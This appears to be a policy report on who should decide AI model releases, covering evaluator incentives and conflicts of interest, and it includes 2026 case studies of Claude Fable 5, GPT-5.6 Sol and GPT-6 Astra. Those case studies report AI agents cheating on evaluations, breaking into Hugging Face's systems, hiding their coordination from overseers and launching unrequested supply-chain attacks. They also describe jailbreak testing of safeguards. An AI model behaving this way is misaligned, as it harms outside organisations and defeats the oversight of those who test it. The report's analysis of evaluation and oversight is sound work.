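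Landolt and colleagues find that such a window is better for defenders than either immediate release or no release, and remains the developer's best choice across the range of capabilities they considered. Their capability estimates came from a panel of language models, so they are weak evidence about real attacks. But Mozilla's experience shows that defenders can use the time. It found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the model's public release.

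The window works only while attackers lack an equivalent model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds the possibility that they get one elsewhere, by stealing weights, imitating a hosted model or using a competitor's release. In its baseline, which uses assumed rates, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. After one year of withholding, 61% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would have one, so immediate release would give new access to the other 39% and 50%. It would also give access to nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model.

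Withholding weights delays amateurs most and may delay defenders more than it delays a state agency. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish weights. The model includes a separate penalty because nobody can recall weights once they are published, and each of the four policies, which range from controlled access to releasing weights with few restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

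Commey counts a defender-first window as useful if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment takes three months on average and attackers find a substitute at the baseline rate, a six-month window succeeds 74% of the time and a twelve-month window 80%. If competition cuts the attackers' average time to three months as well, those figures fall to 49% and 50%, so waiting beyond the first few months achieves almost nothing.

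Neither model includes an evaluator, but both help show what an evaluator could usefully decide. Tests on an AI system can help establish how much it would add to an attacker's abilities and how quickly defenders could put it to use, but they reveal little about when a rival will release something similar. A developer may know more about that, but Commey describes a private laboratory as weighing its profit against only part of the harm, so it has reason to choose too short a window.

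If an evaluator controls only one developer's releases, insisting on a longer wait protects people only until a competitor releases an equivalent model. If evaluators had the same power over all the leading developers, they could also delay many of the equivalent models, but not those that attackers stole or got from developers in countries outside the arrangement.

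## Whether the interests of evaluators and developers align

Most of the economic models take each party's bias as given. For AI releases, each party's potential gains and losses suggest the direction of its bias, and occasionally its rough size. An evaluator may have reasons both to be lenient, because it hopes for a repeat contract, and to be strict, because it fears approving a dangerous model.

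### What developers gain and lose from a release

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in the memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, which is a reason to charge them for evaluations. But if the companies also design and interpret the tests, they can choose ones their models will do well on, or read the results generously. Competition also encourages companies to release models. Anthropic gave its rivals' likely conduct as a reason for replacing its old promise to pause.

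Reputation and the law can bring developers' interests closer to those of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think competitive, reputational and legal pressures explain why most leading developers do some safety testing, but they found participation uneven. In January 2026 they described OpenAI and Anthropic as having continuing relationships with outside evaluators, and Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent. A developer that gets bad press for reporting one incident also has a reason to hide the next. Reputation restrains a developer only when people can trace the harm to its model. Customers will notice if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but if attackers use downloaded weights to plan an attack, people may never learn which model they used.

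Liability could make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would gain $10 billion from a safe release, and the public would gain the same. If an accident would cost $20 billion and courts would make the company pay for all of it, the company and the public have the same release threshold, meaning the highest chance of an accident at which release is still worth the risk. It is 10/(10 + 20), or 33%. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the company can still lose only $100 billion, so its threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, while the public's is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Even perfect courts would therefore leave a developer too willing to release the models that could do the most harm. Insurance has limits too, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their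 policies.

Employees can push a developer toward caution or away from it. They know more about a model's faults than most outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues propose that the most demanding audits include bounties and protected channels for whistleblowers. But many AI experts hold shares in the companies that build frontier models, and while those companies remain private, even former employees can't easily sell their shares at short notice.

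Developers' stated safety aims are hard to weigh. A published safety framework is some evidence of good faith, but Brundage and colleagues find that frameworks often set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and that claims about safeguards are often vague. A developer's interests are probably close to the public's on faults that customers would notice and that it would have to pay for. Where the harm would be extreme or hard to trace, its financial incentives favour release, and the public has to rely much more on its stated aims.

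### What pulls evaluators in each direction

An evaluator that depends on contracts from the companies it tests has a reason to please them. A flat fee avoids the worst form of this problem, where the evaluator earns more for a favourable result. But the evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

Evaluators that take no money from developers still need access to their models. Developers take part voluntarily and can refuse next time, so Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would put that access at risk. This pressure probably affects publication more than private advice, because a developer that wants to fix its model has a reason to welcome warnings that it would not want published.

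Confidentiality terms also affect what the public learns more than what the developer learns. An evaluator acting for the developer can report effectively under strict secrecy, but when the evaluator is acting for the public, secrecy removes the embarrassment that might make a developer act on an unwelcome report. Some secrecy also protects the public. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's institute, its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but would withhold details such as biological and hacking datasets and ways of breaking safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers or contaminate future tests.

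Owning shares in a developer gives evaluators a direct stake in its launches. If an evaluator owns $1 million of the developer's stock and blocking a launch would lower the share price by 5%, blocking it would cost the evaluator $50,000, whatever the tests found. Job prospects are a less visible stake. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. In a field that small, an evaluator's next employer may well be the company they are testing.

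Other incentives make evaluators stricter. An evaluator whose mission is to prevent catastrophes will attract staff who worry about them, and its reputation depends on not missing one. It is also more likely to be blamed for approving a model that helps someone cause a disaster than for blocking a harmless one, because nobody finds out that the blocked model would have been harmless.

The strength of these incentives depends on who makes the release decision. When the developer decides, it takes most of the blame for a harmful release, so an evaluator that only reports has less reason to be overcautious. Evaluator control would shift much of that blame to the evaluator and give developers more reason to influence it. A developer that can launch anyway gains only a little credibility from a favourable report, but if the evaluator decides, the whole launch depends on its approval. An evaluator's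 conduct today is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with a veto.

An evaluator's dependence on the developer can partly offset its excess caution. In the earlier example with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, the release thresholds were 10% for the public, 25% for the developer and 2.7% for the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator controls release, but its dependence on the developer moves its threshold towards the developer's. If the threshold moves a third of the way, it reaches the public's 10%. The public does better than with a fully independent evaluator until the threshold has moved about two thirds of the way, to 17%.

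The possibility that dependence on developers could move an evaluator's threshold closer to the public's is a weak argument for dependence. If an evaluator already shared the public's threshold, any shift would make its judgments worse, and nobody knows where real evaluators start. Dependence can also lead an evaluator to skip tests that might produce unwelcome results, which leaves it with less evidence to judge against any threshold.

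### Paid firms, charities and government institutes

Evaluators differ in which of these pressures they are most exposed to. The table is inferred from how each kind of evaluator gets its funding and access.

| Kind of evaluator | Reasons to be lenient | Reasons to be strict |
|---|---|---|
| Paid firm | Repeat fees, access, other services it sells to developers | Reputation with investors, insurers and governments |
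| Charity | Access, staff who may want jobs at developers | Mission, donors who fear catastrophe |
| Government institute | Access, a national interest in wide use of AI | Public blame after a disaster |

Brundage and colleagues report that organisations that assess AI generally get their funding from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers.

A charity funded by donations doesn't need the developer's money, but if its donors give because they fear a catastrophe, it may have trouble raising money when it keeps finding nothing alarming. Charities in this field are also small. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. There are so few frontier developers to test that losing access to one would take away a good part of such an organisation's work.

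The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, so it doesn't need fees from developers. However, ministers can cut its budget or change its priorities. For this reason, Thurnherr and colleagues warn against letting government institutes become a single point of failure.

Governments also want people to use AI. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), institutes from nine countries and the European Union describe third-party evaluators as crucial to supporting trusted adoption. An institute that regards adoption as part of its job has a reason to consider the benefits of a release, while a charity devoted to preventing catastrophe may not. Promoting adoption doesn't require leniency, though, since a disaster would destroy the trust it depends on.

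### Rules for keeping evaluators independent

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with deep access check a developer's safety claims and its practices as a whole. Some of them work for evaluators and so have an interest in demand for auditing, though the proposed rules would also restrict evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues' first rule is that an audit firm should avoid "material revenue dependence" on any one client. Revenue is material when it could reasonably seem to threaten the firm's independence. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher one because it has so few frontier developers.

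An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from its clients would need at least seven clients to get less than 15% of its income from each, and at least eleven to get less than 10%. METR counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks. If three evaluators divided those twelve equally, each would have four clients and get a quarter of its income from each one. An evaluator could lower that share by also working for smaller AI companies or selling other services, but Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and work such as consulting.

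Brundage and colleagues would prefer individual auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but worry that a complete ban might exclude too many of the few qualified people. They would instead bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the developer directly and require the lead to disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any shares they hold. Brundage and colleagues leave open how to treat an index fund that includes a frontier company.

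Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Where a long period would leave too few experts, someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. They recognize that a lead auditor could present a subcontractor's work as their own, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

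AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, contains similar requirements. It was published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues say AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and cite it for the principle that pay should not depend on results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the Forum's minimum conditions also cover access to models and when evaluators with a conflict should step aside.

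Disclosure lets readers discount a report but doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. If every qualified evaluator discloses that it depends on the same few developers, readers still have no independent evaluator to consult. Brundage and colleagues accept that rules about contracts aren't enough and want progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't involve the audited company. The money could come from insurers, large customers in high-stakes sectors, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry.

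They don't pick one, because there is little evidence on how well such schemes work beyond a few studies, such as an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat. They think insurers have strong reasons to want accurate findings. Those reasons apply only to losses up to the policy's limit. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion after a disaster has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $2 billion or $1 trillion.

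### A simulated market with a paid evaluator

Dave and colleagues simulated how payment might affect evaluation. Their model has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes benchmark scores, which influence customers and funders, and the number of benchmarks grows from four to thirteen. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others.

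Dave and colleagues mainly measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well it serves the customers whose needs that benchmark most closely matches. They first studied an evaluator that keeps its test questions and scoring secret, which is supposed to stop developers from training for the test. In the runs with language models, switching from fully public to fully secret benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was a clinical reasoning benchmark, whose secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the developers were strong, and less for medical knowledge. An evaluator can therefore publish misleading scores even without a conflict of interest.

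In the version with a paid evaluator, each developer can pay to submit up to ten variants of its model a month and keep the best score. Paying also gives it an early indication of how new benchmarks will be scored. Keeping only the best score inflates results even if every test is honest, just as reporting only the best of several safety tests does. The best of ten equally good attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level, though the approximation Dave and colleagues use would give 2.1. They cite the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

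Dave and colleagues ran the paid version with language models only twice, each time alongside a matching run without payment. The average gap between scores and satisfaction widened by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. One developer gained 8 percentage points of market share on average while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by 2 points. Market concentration, measured as the sum of the companies' squared market shares, fell by 0.029, but it rose by 0.041 in 30 runs with fixed rules. They don't consider either effect on concentration established.

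Two runs are far too few to estimate the size of any effect, and the simulation doesn't include a release decision. It does show one way payment can distort results even when the evaluator never alters a score to please a client. The simulated evaluator charges a flat fee per submission, so a rule against tying pay to results wouldn't prevent the distortion.

### Matching the evaluator to the risk

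Since every kind of evaluator has some bias, a government could choose a different kind for each risk. Thurnherr and colleagues work out how to make this choice for developing evaluations. They consider four options: a government institute develops them alone, the institute works with contractors, outside organisations develop them with grants, or the AI company develops them itself.

The first step of their two-step procedure is to identify who can develop the evaluation. Some criteria concern the risk, such as what expertise it requires, how urgent it is and whether the work involves classified information. Others concern the method, such as how much access to the model it needs, what it costs and what technical skills it takes.

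The second step is to choose among the capable candidates. Thurnherr and colleagues ask who would produce an effective evaluation fastest and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, they also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty evaluation, and how quickly.

They assign tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons to government institutes, because the test developers may need classified information and very deep access, and the harm would fall on outsiders. For tests of whether a model helps people with hacking, or with biological work based on unclassified information, they recommend funding several outside organisations and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop some tests that others can verify.

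Thurnherr and colleagues note that developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation can be hard to separate, though they don't discuss who should decide on release. By extension, independence matters most where the harm would fall on outsiders and the result would be hard to check, since a biased evaluator does less damage if someone else can rerun its tests.

They also suggest that a government institute could negotiate access for outside evaluators. A developer that wanted to punish a critical evaluator would then have to quarrel with the government as well, so the evaluator would have less reason to soften its report.

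### How much agreement is enough

No evaluator's interests will be identical to the developer's or the public's. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how closely an agent's values must match a person's before she should let it decide for her. Their agents are AI systems working for people, so applying the results to evaluators is an inference.

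They first prove that a principal can reasonably be willing to hand an agent any decision at all only under a very demanding condition. If she learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to find that whenever she strictly preferred one option to another, the agent did too. The developer and evaluator from the earlier example, with release thresholds of 5% and 2%, fail this test. Thresholds of 5% and 4.9% would also fail, since a model's risk could fall between them.

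The condition is much weaker for one kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent is badly underconfident and says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when dry weather is certain. At any price for the bet, the principal does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by relying on her own 50%. But if she knew the agent had said 60%, she would know that rain was certain, and she would want to overrule the agent when it refused an expensive bet.

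For AI releases, much depends on how many models have a risk between the two thresholds. Suppose again that a safe release is worth 1 to the developer and a harmful one is worth −19, that the thresholds are 5% and 2%, and that only the evaluator can discover a model's risk. The table compares two invented groups of models.

| Proportion of models with a risk of 1% / 3% / 20% | Developer's average payoff if it decides without the tests | Developer's average payoff if the evaluator decides |
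|---|---|---|
| 75% / 10% / 15% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Without the tests, the developer releases every model in both groups because the average risk is below 5%. In the first group, the evaluator blocks the very dangerous models and disagrees with the developer about only one model in ten. Handing over the decision therefore triples the developer's payoff. In the second group, the evaluator blocks most of the models the developer would have been glad to release. The evaluator is equally biased in both groups, but it is aligned enough with the developer to make handing over the decision worthwhile only in the first.

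Herrmann and colleagues, like Xu, leave out the option of asking the evaluator for advice. In the first group, the models the evaluator wants to hold back have an average risk of 13%, so the developer would follow a recommendation and it would work as well as delegation. In the second group, the models the evaluator wants to hold back have an average risk of 4.9%, so the developer would ignore the advice.

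The paper also discusses "reach", the possibility that an agent may face different decisions from the ones the principal would have faced. This probably applies to evaluator control, because developers would behave differently if they needed approval. They might add safeguards before applying, which would make the evaluator's decisions easier, or they might avoid the evaluator by keeping their riskiest models for internal use. Past releases can't show how many future ones would fall between the two thresholds.

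A right to decide on every model at every stage of release therefore needs far more agreement than a narrower right, for example to decide whether to publish the weights of models with strong hacking abilities. If the public is the principal, the same applies to the developer, which makes all of these decisions today.

### The charge that evaluators lend developers credibility

Some critics who worry about catastrophic risk think outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that when no rule obliges a developer to act on a bad result, testing lets it look supervised while giving up little. They also think a developer should have to show that its model is safe, whereas evaluators look for evidence that it is dangerous and the release goes ahead if they don't find enough. Evaluators depend on developers for access and often know their staff well, so people may mistake an evaluator's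 silence for reassurance.

Developers value the credibility that outside assessment can bring. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists building confidence in safety claims as one purpose of such assessment. It also mentions extra expertise and independent methods.

Defenders of evaluation reply that this credibility is harmful only if it is undeserved. Customers and insurers benefit from learning that a model really is safer, and careful developers benefit from being able to prove that they are careful. Defenders also argue that governments can't enforce a testing requirement unless people already know how to run the tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, makes its requirement for outside evaluation depend partly on whether developers can find qualified evaluators.

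The critics are right that an evaluator without power can make a developer look more constrained than it is. That is a reason to change the arrangement, and evaluator control would answer part of the objection. A developer that couldn't release a model without an evaluator's approval would carry more of the burden of proof, provided the evaluator refused approval when the evidence was inconclusive. The critics also think the money for evaluations would do more good if spent on campaigns for binding rules. The defenders' argument about preparation doesn't settle that, because a field can have capable evaluators for years without a law that uses them.

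### Telling shared interests from capture

An evaluator may approve a model because it and the developer both want a safe product and the tests went well. It may also approve the model because it can't risk offending the developer, which critics call capture. In both cases, outsiders see an approval and a friendly relationship.

A long run of approvals doesn't establish whether an evaluator is honest or captured. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. An honest evaluator flags 80% of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones, while a captured evaluator never flags anything. The honest evaluator then approves 92% of models, so it would approve ten in a row 43% of the time. Someone who initially thought the evaluator was equally likely to be honest or captured should still think there is a 30% chance that it is honest after ten approvals. If the developer fixes faults before the final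 test, the honest evaluator will approve even more often. Outsiders would therefore need to see the initial test results as well as the final ones to distinguish an honest evaluator from a captured one.

Readers learn more about an evaluator's independence from cases where honesty would hurt its interests. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do. An evaluator that does this risks its relationship with the developer. One that says only that it found no problems in the tests it could run may be serving the developer's interests, or it may have had too little evidence to say more. Readers can't tell which unless it publishes what it asked for and didn't get.

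A second evaluator that doesn't depend on the developer could also repeat the tests on approved models. With the numbers above, and assuming the two evaluators don't tend to miss the same dangers, a second evaluator as good as an honest first one would flag about eight in every hundred approved models if the first was captured, and about two if it was honest. This comparison would take years, because major releases are infrequent. It would go faster if the second evaluator also tested models with deliberately planted faults and checked how many of those faults the first evaluator had reported.

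Whether it is good for an evaluator to share the developer's preferences can depend on whose interests count. Such an evaluator is ideal for a developer that wants advice, because in Crawford and Sobel's model closer interests allow more precise reports. If the developer is too willing to take risks, the public gets better-informed decisions from this evaluator but no extra caution, and giving the evaluator a veto would change very little.

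## How evaluators' findings were used in AI releases of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 developers heard from outside evaluators and then made their own release decisions, as OpenAI did with o3. Developers still made most of the decisions in 2026, but test results were more alarming and the US government had begun to step in. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to trace what evaluators found and what happened next for three models released in the summer of 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

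Most of the evidence comes from the two developers, who chose which results to publish. Both are also among the developers that work most regularly with outside evaluators, so reporting probably worked better in these cases than across the industry.

### Claude Fable 5 and the order to withdraw it

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and added stronger safeguards to Fable 5 so that anyone could use it.

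According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get around those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would open up a wide range of prohibited tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist.

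Researchers at Amazon found a narrow one within days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order placing both models under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

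Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but thought it did little harm. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it.

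A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a different account, saying that Anthropic had been overconfident and that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

Amazon's finding was verifiable evidence in the economists' sense, since Anthropic could and did check it. In the economists' models, such evidence resolves the disagreement because the recipient then knows everything it needs to decide. Here the two sides agreed on what the AI model had done but drew opposite conclusions because they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much an attacker gains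 over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

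Of the three cases, this comes closest to outside control of a release decision, but the White House exercised that control, not the evaluator, and it acted about a day after a call from a company. If the center's view of the old safeguards was as favourable as Anthropic reports, an evaluator with the final say might well have left Fable 5 on the market. Amazon's warning still deserved attention, because Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and the warning put its own money at risk.

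The order was more disruptive than a veto before 9 June would have been, because it took a product away from people who were already using it instead of delaying its release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned launch date several times and that the government hadn't objected. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. On the day of the order, it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

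### GPT-5.6 Sol and a measurement that failed

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that at the government's request it would release the model first to a small group of partners known to the government. It added that it didn't want this to become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, thirteen days after the announcement.

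OpenAI agreed to the request, so formally it still made the decision, but it may not have felt free to refuse. The government had just forced a competitor's model off the market, and one person told Axios that this amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

Several outside evaluators tested Sol, including METR, whose role was to help establish whether the model could automate AI research. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) couldn't get a reliable figure because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

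| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate was nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the estimates a robust measurement.

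Under a hypothetical safety framework that barred the general release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would pass by METR's standard method and fail by either of the others. Henry and Ottaviani's model supports using an approver that fixes its standard in advance and keeps to it. Such an approver would have kept to METR's standard method, which was already in place, and Sol would have clearly passed on the basis of a number that METR itself didn't trust.

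METR nevertheless concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR had to base this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR would not have had a better measurement if it had controlled the release decision.

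The terms of the evaluation also limited what METR could tell the public. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was only to check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change any conclusions because of the review. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

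OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes the result and links to METR's post. It says that METR didn't consider the measurement robust, but leaves out the three estimates. It also suggests that the cheating may reflect training meant to make the model more persistent and better at following instructions.

### What the other testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found Sol about as capable at hacking as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, or slightly more so. UK AISI found a clearer improvement. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Sol completed all 32 steps in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.

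Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. UK AISI also noted that the simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. It judged that Sol could attack at least a small company's network if security was weak and the model already had access. OpenAI rated Sol High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, and both sets of results fit that rating.

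Apollo Research found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. In 16% of samples, Sol's reasoning mentioned that it was in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo couldn't tell whether Sol recognised tests less often or recognised them just as often but left this out of its reasoning.

The most troubling results came from tests of the safeguards, where UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full abilities. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before the general release, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

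OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made its recommendation, drawing on an internal report on the safeguards, and the company decided that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. OpenAI repaired the specific jailbreak weaknesses that testers reported, but UK AISI also found that more such weaknesses probably remained. OpenAI had to accept or reject that remaining risk as a whole, and it accepted it.

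### When the tests reached real companies

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, hundreds of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* recounts that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found out a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, as did an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

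Evaluators had seen milder versions of this behaviour. METR had reported Sol's cheating in June. UK AISI had recorded attempted cheating in 12% of its hacking-test samples. In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at the institute. METR later investigated the Hugging Face breach and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

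A veto over release would not have prevented the breach, because one of the models had not been released and the agents were working on an internal test.

The breach led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of real organisations because of mistakes in how the tests were set up, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. An outside evaluator that made such mistakes at the same rate would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs. This estimate is rough because a single faulty setup can affect many runs and the count includes only the incidents Anthropic found.

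In these incidents, two of the best-funded AI companies failed to contain their own tests. A government institute's test also produced unexpected outside activity, although its own systems raised the alarm. This weakens the assumption that either developers or evaluators are competent and the other group careless. Testing for dangerous abilities often means switching off the safeguards, so whoever runs the test needs to be good at containment as well as measurement. Evaluator control could move more of this testing, and some of the danger, to outside organisations with smaller security teams.

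It would also raise the question of who pays for the damage. OpenAI could compensate a company that its agents had broken into, but an evaluator with a few dozen staff probably couldn't unless it had insurance or the developer had agreed to cover its losses. An evaluator that could be ruined by one faulty test also has a reason to avoid the most realistic tests, which may be the most informative for a decision-maker.

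### GPT-6 Astra and the developer's own delay

Based on internal evaluations, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, cites the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra as the reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

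By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, after its experts watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's release. It launched the model on 3 September. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI also began monitoring the model's actions when customers used it, which The Next Web (2026) says added 20% to the computing power required.

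OpenAI therefore delayed and restricted a valuable product at real cost, although no evaluator could force it to. This is evidence that developers sometimes hold back without being compelled. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave in ordinary circumstances, because the company had just suffered an embarrassing breach and had seen the government withdraw a competitor's model. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, less than four weeks after its first warning.

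Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In both cases OpenAI acted on its own test results. Outside evaluators' findings led it to repair safeguards, but the published record contains no delay that clearly began with such a finding. This may be partly because a developer sees its own results first and can act before outside evaluators finish testing.

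### Conflicting tests of the same model

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. One of OpenAI's tests recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

UK AISI's results suggest the opposite. Some were public around the time of the launch. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reported that in the institute's tests Astra had sometimes gone beyond its assigned task, even when the instructions spelled out the limits, and had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The institute published fuller results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. With OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, Astra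 completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol.

Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in the institute's. Both results could be right. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is more skilled, so Sol may have started attacks that it couldn't finish. Astra's training had also concentrated on respecting security restrictions, and a model can learn to behave well in situations like those in its training without behaving well everywhere.

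OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem six days after the launch, when customers were already using the model. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of how the test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

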